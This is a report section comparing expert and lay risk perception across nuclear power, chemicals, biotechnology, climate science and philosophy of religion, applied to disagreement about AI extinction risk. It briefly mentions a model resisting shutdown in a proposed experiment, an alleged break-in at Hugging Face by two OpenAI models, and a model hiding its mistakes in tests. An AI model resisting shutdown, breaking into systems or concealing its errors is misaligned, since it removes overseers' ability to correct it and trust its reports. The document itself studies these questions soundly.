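In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Philip Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. A motive is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but not evidence that the opinion is false. If a researcher would have warned of extinction however small the danger was, her warning is no reason for a listener to raise or lower his estimate. Working in the industry can make a warning more informative if the person giving it stands to lose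 by it. For example, an engineer with a lot to lose might have only a 30% chance of warning about a large danger and a 5% chance of warning about a small one. A listener who hears his warning should then multiply the odds that the danger is large by six.

Researchers have compared the risk judgments of toxicologists and nuclear scientists with different employers, but nobody has made a similar comparison among AI researchers whose financial stakes are known. Such a study could use the rapid rise in AI companies' value. An engineer who joined just before a jump in the share price may have become far richer than an equally qualified colleague who joined just after it, for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction. An anonymous survey could compare a few hundred such pairs, including people who have since left. If the richer engineers gave clearly lower estimates of the risk, money would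 be the most likely reason.

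## Specialists and the public on nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology

Safety researchers are more worried about AI than most other AI researchers are. With several older technologies, knowledge seems to have reduced worry. Specialists in nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology have mostly been less worried than the public, even when they study harm, as toxicologists do. If technical knowledge usually makes people less worried, either AI differs from those technologies or its safety specialists differ from earlier ones.

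### From first place to twentieth

*Rating the Risks* (1979) describes a late-1970s study in which the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The participants were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 professional risk assessors. They gave the item they considered least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as that item. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reprinted the rankings and made them famous.

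| Rank out of 30 (1 = riskiest) | League of Women Voters | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |

The experts rated nuclear power as much safer than the other groups did, but rated X-rays and swimming as more dangerous. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of people each activity killed per year, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths, so the high correlation is weaker evidence of their knowledge than it appears. A layperson who knew every death figure, but thought a danger was worse when other people impose it, would have matched the figures less closely.

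Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether scientists understand it. Many of these were correlated, and two dimensions summarised them well. In Slovic's 1987 account, "dread" is high for hazards that frighten people, seem uncontrollable and could kill many at once. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to do damage. Nuclear power was at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics, whereas X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, seemed familiar and seldom fatal. Dread, severity and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years almost perfectly predicted the League members' and students' average risk ratings. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

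Much of the disagreement about nuclear power concerned disasters. More than a quarter of respondents thought it would kill at least 100,000 people in a disastrous year. A US government study had calculated that the worst credible accident would promptly kill 3,300 people and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in the next year. That averages less than 0.002 deaths a year. Even if the accident killed 100,000 people, the average would be only 0.05, so anyone who accepts those odds and ranks risks by annual deaths will put nuclear power near the bottom.

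Extinction caused by AI would presumably score about as high on dread and unfamiliarity as anything could, so this research implies that laypeople will fear it more than experts do. But the experts' method of counting annual deaths would be a poor way to rate the risk from AI, because its worst harm could happen only once and hasn't happened yet.

### Radon and modified food

Specialists sometimes worry more than the public. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Ann Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of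 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution.

Knowing about radiation therefore makes people more worried about some sources and less worried about others. Experts may often seem calmer than the public partly because researchers like to study technologies that the public is already upset about. Almost any other group will look calm when the comparison is about the public's greatest fear. For example, *Gene Technology in the eyes of the public and experts* (Sjöberg, 2004) surveyed 469 members of the public in Sweden, who rated genetically modified food the worst of 18 technologies.

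*Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology* (Savadori, Savio and colleagues, 2004) found that the public in Italy considered every application of biotechnology riskier than experts did. Both groups considered uses in food riskier than uses in medicine. The experts also considered the applications more useful, and people who value a technology may be more forgiving of its dangers. Expected harms and benefits predicted how risky both groups considered modified food. The public's estimates also depended on how familiar the applications seemed and how well people thought scientists understood them.

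### What toxicologists know

Toxicologists are perhaps the closest counterpart to AI safety researchers, because both study how something useful can do harm. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 study by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic that compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The two groups differed most on dose. Toxicologists hold that any substance is poisonous in a large enough amount and that a small enough amount usually does little harm, while many laypeople treated chemicals as either safe or dangerous, whatever the amount. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer.

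This is a good example of learning that lowers worry, because the toxicologists knew a well-established fact about the danger that most of the public did not. AI safety has no equally well-established fact that would make an informed person more worried. Instrumental convergence is an argument about future machines, and some well-informed people reject it.

In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a follow-up in Canada, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues surveyed 150 toxicologists, about 31% of the national society, and 1,506 members of the public. The public was more likely than the toxicologists to choose "high risk" for 36 of the 38 hazards compared. But only 43% of the toxicologists agreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment.

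They also disagreed when shown the same evidence. Slovic and colleagues gave them the results of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strongly each suggested that the chemical causes cancer. Only eight respondents gave the same four answers as the majority of the government panel that had reviewed the studies. Those who saw more evidence of cancer were more likely to be women and to think nuclear power dangerous, an opinion unrelated to the studies. Ratings of different hazards were also positively correlated, at 0.50 for nuclear power and chemical pollution and 0.32 even for nuclear power and street drugs.

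Toxicologists who agree about dose can therefore still let their general sense of how dangerous the world is affect their technical judgments. A similar effect may explain why the same people in the XPT tended to give high estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) argues that values influence scientists' views of risk most when they work at the limits of their expertise, and surely no one's expertise extends to AI extinction.

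### Knowledge within groups and between them

*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) comes closest to this report's question because it measured knowledge as well as worry. The survey, conducted in Colorado and New Mexico, included members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and business associations, along with state legislators and the public. All respondents answered three true-or-false questions about radiation.

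| Group | People | Average score out of 3 | Saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in transporting nuclear waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1,011 | 2.27 | 28% |
| Business association members | 821 | 1.46 | 37% |
| State legislators | 98 | 1.41 | 27% |
| Sierra Club members | 947 | 1.35 | 71% |
| General public | 1,098 | 0.87 | 65% |

In all five groups, people who scored higher on knowledge saw less risk in nuclear waste. Knowledge explains much less of the difference between groups. Sierra Club members scored almost as well as legislators and business people but were about twice as likely to see serious risk. They also knew more than the public and worried slightly more. People who already worry about nuclear waste have a reason to join an environmental group, so this does not show that learning about radiation frightened them.

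The test also favoured people who were not worried about radiation, because all three correct answers were reassuring. They were that man-made radiation has not produced new species, that it affects people in the same way as natural radiation, and that the body can repair some radiation damage. Someone who knew nothing about radiation but assumed it was fairly harmless would probably have scored full marks. A specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, helped to write the questions, and Sandia paid for the survey. Field's test of AI researchers had the opposite weakness, because worried people were especially likely to have come across the safety concepts it covered.

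Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also asked how people would react if a neutral source told them that the risks were greater, or smaller, than they had believed. People in every group said they would be more willing to raise their estimate than to lower it. The difference was largest among Sierra Club members and smallest among scientists. One scientist explained that underestimating a danger has worse consequences than overestimating it. If people behave this way, someone who reads an even mix of good and bad news about AI could become steadily more worried without learning anything that justifies it. But the question was hypothetical, and people who followed the news more often did not see more risk in nuclear waste.

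### Field and employer

Scientists also disagreed with one another. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same people. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. This is a little like the difference between alignment and capabilities researchers, in that the people closer to the technology were less worried. But life scientists were also more worried about the environment in general and more opposed to imposing risks on people without their consent, so their knowledge of biology may not explain why they saw greater nuclear risks.

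Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk, regardless of field, than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories or as business consultants. This is an affiliation effect: similarly trained specialists with different kinds of employer judged risk differently. Both states have large federal nuclear facilities, so many of the federal scientists may have worked with the technology they were judging.

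In the toxicology surveys, respondents' answers varied with their affiliation. The table shows the share of toxicologists who agreed with two statements about animal tests.

| Statement | Survey | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in people | US | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| The same | Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
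| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's | Canada | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |

Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as their colleagues did, but trusted them less when a test found that a chemical caused cancer. If they had known the tests to be unreliable, they should have doubted them in both cases. The pattern looks like motivated reasoning, in which people examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence.

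The gap may have a more innocent explanation. Industry toxicologists may see more cases in which the huge doses often given to research animals cause tumours that ordinary exposure would not. The Canadian industry toxicologists also had more experience than the academics of testing products and working with human subjects, and Slovic and colleagues warn that they could not separate such differences from the effect of the employer. Each category had at most 60 people, so the Canadian gap taken alone could be due to chance, though the larger American gap in the same direction makes that less likely.

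British toxicologists in industry also viewed chemicals more favourably than academics did, according to a survey of 312 members of their national society described in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996). In *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998) surveyed 19 senior managers at a major British chemical company and found that they perceived less risk than the toxicologists did. The managers presumably knew less toxicology, so greater knowledge probably doesn't explain their lower estimates, though 19 people from one company is a very small sample.

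The matching medians in ESPAI do not rule out the toxicologists' kind of bias among AI researchers, because the survey did not include a worrying result for them to interpret. An experimenter could check for this bias by showing a random half of them a test in which a model resisted being switched off, and the other half the same test with a reassuring result. Both halves would then judge whether similar models would behave the same way in ordinary use. If company researchers distrusted the alarming version more than the reassuring one, and alignment researchers did the reverse, both groups would be letting their position affect how they interpret evidence.

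### Did the experts really differ, and were they right?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies, including several of the best known, and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Their main objection to the studies was that the expert samples probably had a higher share of men and of highly educated people, two groups that tend to perceive less risk.

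In a later study of the millennium bug, a flaw that threatened to make computers misread dates in 2000, the experts and laypeople differed in gender and education. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) note in *Aviation Risk Perception* that 93% of the experts were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople, and that 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. Gender alone could explain only a small difference in their risk ratings. If women in both groups rated the bug one point riskier than men did, the experts' average would be only 0.3 points lower because more of them were men. Education could explain more, but comparing only people with the same education may remove part of what makes someone an expert.

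The objection seems stronger for accuracy than for the existence of a difference. A gap as large as that on transporting nuclear waste, 65% of the public against 28% of scientists, can't be blamed mainly on the number of men. But before 2002 only one study had checked experts' judgments of the size of risks against the facts, and it had 15 experts. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) then compared insurance underwriters with university students. The underwriters were only modestly more accurate about life-threatening events. Both groups overestimated the probabilities, though Wright and colleagues report that both were quite good at ranking the events by likelihood.

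Thomson and colleagues answered the criticism about unmatched samples by comparing 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The experienced pilots gave lower risk ratings to five of 13 kinds of incident, four of which were among the rarest. The average correlation between risk ratings and how often the incidents had happened was 0.29 for the experienced pilots and −0.04 for the trainees. The experienced pilots' correlation was low partly because they also considered how deadly an incident would be.

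This is decent evidence that experience can make people both calmer and more accurate. But across the two groups, those with more flying hours more often chose the riskier option in imagined situations, such as overloading a helicopter to rescue injured people. Thomson and colleagues suggest that this may be overconfidence. The pilots were also about 11 years older than the trainees on average, so age may have contributed. An engineer who has trained dozens of models without a disaster could likewise be right to relax, or could have got used to the danger.

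### AI experts and the American public

AI experts are less worried than the public about AI's general effects, as specialists are about nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it had identified from AI conference programmes. It surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024.

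| View of AI | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too, since most AI experts are men. Pew found that 63% of the male experts expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the female experts. But even the women were about twice as likely as the public to be optimistic, so gender cannot explain the whole gap. Pew also found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

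Neither the public nor the experts seem to have changed their minds quickly. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have a positive effect, almost the same share as among Pew's experts.

These questions cover jobs, medicine and loneliness as well as catastrophe, and someone can expect AI to do a lot of good while giving it a 10% chance of killing everyone. In YouGov polls in 2025, roughly four in ten Americans said they were concerned that AI might end the human race, but their answers don't show how likely they thought it was either. The public's median estimates of about 2% and 15% fall on either side of AI researchers' 5%. Safety specialists' medians range from 10% to 30%, above all of these estimates except the 15%.

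If the public's figure is really 2%, worry increases from the public to AI researchers to safety specialists. If it is 15%, AI researchers worry less than the public, and safety specialists worry more than AI researchers. The second pattern would fit Pew's results, but nobody can tell which is right until a survey asks all three groups the same question about extinction, with the same deadline and response format.

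### Whether AI is an exception

Life scientists worried more about nuclear waste than physicists did, so a difference in worry between safety specialists and other AI researchers would not by itself make AI unusual. It would be more unusual if the people who study a technology's dangers were more worried than the public. Toxicologists were much less worried about chemicals than the public was, even though a frightening chemical makes their work look important.

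How people enter each field may explain the contrast. Someone can become a toxicologist because she likes biology and a drug company is hiring, but people mostly go into AI alignment because they already think advanced AI could be dangerous. In that respect, alignment researchers resemble the Sierra Club members more than the toxicologists, although they know far more about their subject than a three-question test could show. Insurers and regulators could eventually employ thousands of AI testers who took the job for ordinary reasons. If those testers started out no more worried than other engineers and became more worried as they worked, AI would look like a real exception, or at least a case similar to radon.

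The comparison with older technologies is weakest on feedback. Toxicologists can give rats different doses and count the tumours. Thomson and colleagues describe a framework by Bolger and Wright in which experts judge well if the task resembles their daily work and they can learn from accurate data about past judgments. If neither is true, there is no reason to expect them to do better than beginners. Aviation accidents are rare, but investigators publish their causes, and the chance that a helicopter's hydraulics will fail stays about the same for years, so pilots can keep learning from old accidents.

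AI developers can investigate accidents too, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models. But the systems change within months, so one model's failure rate may be a poor guide to that of a much more capable successor, and investigating accidents cannot measure how often advanced AI causes extinction. This makes it risky to argue that fears of AI are exaggerated because people once exaggerated the danger of food additives. The toxicologists who disagreed with the public had dose measurements to support them, but neither an AI researcher who dismisses extinction nor an alignment researcher who puts its probability at 30% has equivalent evidence.

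## Expertise and selection in climate science and the philosophy of religion

In climate science and the philosophy of religion, as in AI safety, specialists are more likely to hold a contested view than researchers in related specialties. Climate scientists are more likely than other Earth scientists to think that people are warming the planet, and philosophers of religion are far more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. But the climate scientists seem to agree mainly because of the evidence, whereas most of the philosophers of religion who believe in God apparently did so before they began studying the subject.

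### Climate scientists and other Earth scientists

For a survey published in January 2009, two researchers invited 10,257 Earth scientists, mostly at American universities and government laboratories, and 3,146 (31%) took part. Overall, 82% thought human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climate scientists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77 (97%) agreed. Agreement was lowest among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits (48 of 103, or 47%), and meteorologists (23 of 36, or 64%). A Gallup poll suggested that about 58% of the American public would have agreed.

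Seventy-seven people is a small group, but the true figure for such specialists is unlikely to be below about 90%. Most later surveys found smaller differences in the same direction. The surveys' wording varied, so comparisons within a row of the table are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| People surveyed | Whole sample who saw a human cause | Those closest to climate research |
|---|---|---|
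| Members of two American scientific societies, 1991 | 66% of 400 | 67% of 97 |
| Earth scientists, 2009 | 82% of 3,146 | 97% of 77 |
| Authors of climate papers and public critics, 2012 | 84% of 1,461 | 89% of 623 |
| Natural scientists at a group of American universities, 2014 | 92% of 698 | 97% of 306 |
| Members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2015 | 87% of 3,748 | 93% of 132 |

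Selection could in principle produce this pattern. In the 2009 survey, the odds of agreement were about 4.6 to 1 in the whole sample and 37.5 to 1 among the specialists. If nobody changed their mind, Earth scientists who agreed would have to be about eight times as likely as the others to become publishing climate specialists. That is a large difference, but people worried about AI may well be eight times as likely as others to go into AI alignment.

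The 1991 row is evidence against selection. Gallup asked members of the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union whether human-induced greenhouse warming was already happening, and those researching global warming were no more convinced than the rest. If climate research had mainly attracted people who already believed in human-caused warming, the researchers should have been more convinced than other members. In 2007, Farnsworth and Lichter put the same question to members of the same societies, and 84% of 489 agreed. Opinion seems to have shifted as evidence accumulated, and specialists ended up the most convinced. But the 1991 group included only 97 researchers, so the survey could have missed a gap of ten percentage points. People who joined the field later, once the climate had become a political cause, may also have been more strongly selected.

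### Why expertise is the better explanation

The best evidence that the specialists are right comes from physical measurements, not the surveys. Weather stations, ocean buoys, satellites and shrinking glaciers all show warming, and a fault in the weather stations would not make glaciers shrink. Temperatures at different heights help to identify the cause. A brighter sun should warm both the surface and the stratosphere, while extra carbon dioxide should warm the surface and cool the stratosphere. The stratosphere has cooled, and ozone loss explains only part of the cooling. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted the effect of carbon dioxide in 1967, well before anyone had a long record of stratospheric temperatures.

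Climate scientists have also made forecasts that others could check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the team accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. A person who merely went along with colleagues in accepting human-caused warming could not have produced such forecasts.

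Some doubters changed their minds after examining the data themselves. The physicist Richard Muller distrusted the existing temperature records and assembled a team to rebuild them. A foundation linked to Charles Koch, an industrialist who also funded opponents of climate policy, provided part of the money. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that people were causing almost all of it. One convert is weak evidence, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked with the team, found its argument about the cause unconvincing. But Muller was looking for errors and had the skill to find them, so his agreement is more informative than that of a student who learned the same conclusion in a lecture.

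### Who counts as a climate expert

The economist Richard Tol objects that the level of agreement depends on whom one counts. From the same set of studies, he extracted figures ranging from 7% to 100%. The 7% comes from a group that researchers had selected for being unconvinced, so it is not a serious estimate. But it shows that anyone who defines experts partly by their opinions can get whatever level of agreement they like.

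Defining experts by their publications is better but not perfectly neutral. If journals turned away good papers by sceptics, or sceptics left the field because of hostile colleagues, those still publishing would agree with each other whatever the evidence showed. The main reply to Tol came from researchers who had run several of the surveys, so they had a stake in the answer too. The temperature record and the successful forecasts matter because they don't depend on who counts as an expert.

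Tol also challenged a count of published papers. Of 11,944 abstracts on global warming or global climate change, 4,014 took a position on the cause, and 97% of those attributed the warming to humans. Tol counted the abstracts that took no position as not endorsing a human cause, which lowers the figure to below 35%. The same method would make geologists appear not to agree on plate tectonics, because hardly any of them restate it.

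The level of agreement also depends on what counts as agreeing. Stenhouse and colleagues surveyed members of the American Meteorological Society in 2013. Of those who published mainly on climate, 78% said the warming was mostly human-caused, and another 10% thought people and nature had contributed equally. The team reached 93% by adding those who, when asked again, accepted that people had made some contribution. The specialists could still disagree widely about how much damage to expect, which none of these figures measures.

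### Theism among philosophers of religion

In a 2020 survey of 1,785 professional philosophers, 78% of philosophers of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers, excluding those who chose neither theism nor atheism. This was one of the survey's two largest gaps between specialists and non-specialists, both of which were in the philosophy of religion. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) compares three earlier surveys, in which 60.5% to 73.1% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% to 23.9% of other philosophers.

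Most philosophers of religion are theists, and they know the arguments about God better than anyone, so a person who always deferred to specialists would have to become a theist. Few atheist philosophers feel pressure to convert, because they suspect that believers are drawn to the subject. If selection alone explained the theist majority, and nobody ever changed their mind, theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to specialise in the field. That is twice the ratio required for the same explanation in climate science, but it seems easier to believe, because a devout student has an obvious reason to spend her career on the existence of God, whereas few students in the 1980s can have had strong feelings about carbon dioxide.

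De Cruz asked philosophers of religion, recruited through a mailing list and blogs, what had drawn them to the field, and analysed 139 questionnaires. Respondents could give several reasons: 43.9% cited their religious upbringing or identity, 33.1% an interest in the philosophical questions, and 7.2% a wish to spread or defend their views.

Seventeen respondents said they had gone from belief to non-belief, and 13 said they had gone the other way. Of these 30 people, 23 now called themselves theists, atheists or agnostics. If everyone else in those three groups started with roughly their present view, De Cruz's counts imply the following.

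| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began as a believer | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Began as a non-believer | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Believers made up 73% of the group at the start, and theists make up 72% now. Studying the philosophy of religion therefore doesn't seem to have created the theist majority, although it changed some individuals' minds. One respondent lost his faith after reading David Hume's *Dialogues*, and another, who began as an atheist, found the arguments for God stronger the more he studied them.

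A survey of present beliefs alone could not have shown this, and even figures on changes of mind can mislead, because they can seem to favour either side depending on whether people are grouped by their present or their original beliefs. De Cruz points out that atheists and agnostics were much more likely than theists to have switched. In the table, 36% of them are former believers, while 13% of the theists are former non-believers, which could suggest that the arguments favour atheism. But 14% of those who began as believers left, while 34% of those who began as non-believers converted, which could suggest that the arguments favour theism. Both comparisons are correct, because so many people began as believers that the small share who left makes up a large share of today's few non-believers.

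Neither rate measures the strength of the arguments well. De Cruz's respondents were all still in the field. A believer who lost her faith may have moved to the philosophy of physics, and an atheist who converted may have taken up the subject because of the conversion. Both would make the field seem more likely to turn people into believers than it is. Thirty-three respondents had histories too complicated for the main categories, and many changes happened when people were undergraduates, before they had specialised.

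The answers also depend on respondents' memory and honesty. De Cruz expects philosophers to underreport the influence of upbringing because they like to think they base their views on arguments. Converts may not be neutral either, since her *Religious Disagreement* (2015) reported that recent changes in philosophers' religious outlook affected how they assessed religious disagreements.

Among philosophers who answered the general surveys in both 2009 and 2020, 10.1% endorsed theism in 2009 and 10.7% in 2020. This fits the idea that most philosophers settle their views on God before entering the profession, though the result would look the same if similar numbers had adopted and abandoned theism.

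Selection does not show that the specialists are wrong. De Cruz argues that if a Christian took up philosophy of religion because of his upbringing, that fact alone gives him no reason to think his views unreliable. She worries more that philosophers of religion consider too few options, mostly Christianity, a generic theism and scientific naturalism. She compares them to someone who argues carefully for one of three answers to a puzzle in a book, then discovers that the book was missing pages with 27 more answers. That person should become less confident, even if he weighed the first three fairly.

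Selection probably explains less about specialists' views on other philosophical questions. Decision theorists are more likely than other philosophers to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one or both of two boxes that a reliable predictor has already filled. Few people are likely to have entered decision theory because they already favored taking both boxes. The specialists probably formed their view by studying the problem, though they may also have learned it from the same few teachers.

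### What alignment researchers believed at entry

Alignment researchers resemble philosophers of religion in that many enter the field because they already hold a belief it exists to examine. They lack most of what makes climate scientists' agreement persuasive. No instrument measures the chance of extinction as thermometers measure warming, and specialists' forecasting record on AI mainly covers what systems can do, not whether they will escape human control. The climate surveys also concerned the cause of warming that had already happened. An estimate of AI risk is more like an estimate of how likely warming is to make civilisation collapse, and scientists could agree on the cause of warming without agreeing on that.

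A survey like De Cruz's could at least show how much of alignment researchers' worry predates their work. It could cover everyone who started work at a set of alignment organisations in certain years, including those who have since left. Respondents could estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as they saw it before they first read about the subject, when they took the job, and now. They could also explain why they joined and what prompted any change in their estimates. Comparing their answers with old job applications and forum posts would help check their memories. New recruits could give their estimates on arrival and again every year, which would rely less on memory.

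The table shows three invented groups of 200 alignment researchers. In each, 150 people now put the risk above 10%, so an ordinary survey could not distinguish them.

| Invented group | Above 10% when they took the job | Rose above 10% later | Fell to 10% or below later | Above 10% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly selected | 150 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| Worried by the work | 60 | 95 | 5 | 150 |
| Reassured by the work | 190 | 5 | 45 | 150 |

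The second result would rule out selection at entry as the main explanation for the worry, but it would not prove that the researchers had learned something true, because they might have absorbed their colleagues' opinions. Their reasons for changing their minds would help distinguish learning from conformity. A researcher who said "my model hid its mistakes from me in tests" would give better evidence of learning than one who said "everyone I respected was worried". Small differences could also arise by chance. If 20 people rose above 10% and 10 fell below it, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

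The comparison with philosophers of religion is weakest on the origin of the belief. Most people get their first religious views from their parents, long before they can assess an argument for God, but few can have grown up in families that feared superintelligence. Someone might put the risk at 2% when she first hears of it, reach 20% after a year of careful reading, and only then apply for an alignment job. In a survey that began on her first day at work, her worry would look like a result of selection, even if she had learned it from good arguments. The estimate people held before they started reading therefore matters most, but it is also the one they are least likely to remember accurately. Surveying students repeatedly, starting before they choose a specialism, would avoid relying on their memories.
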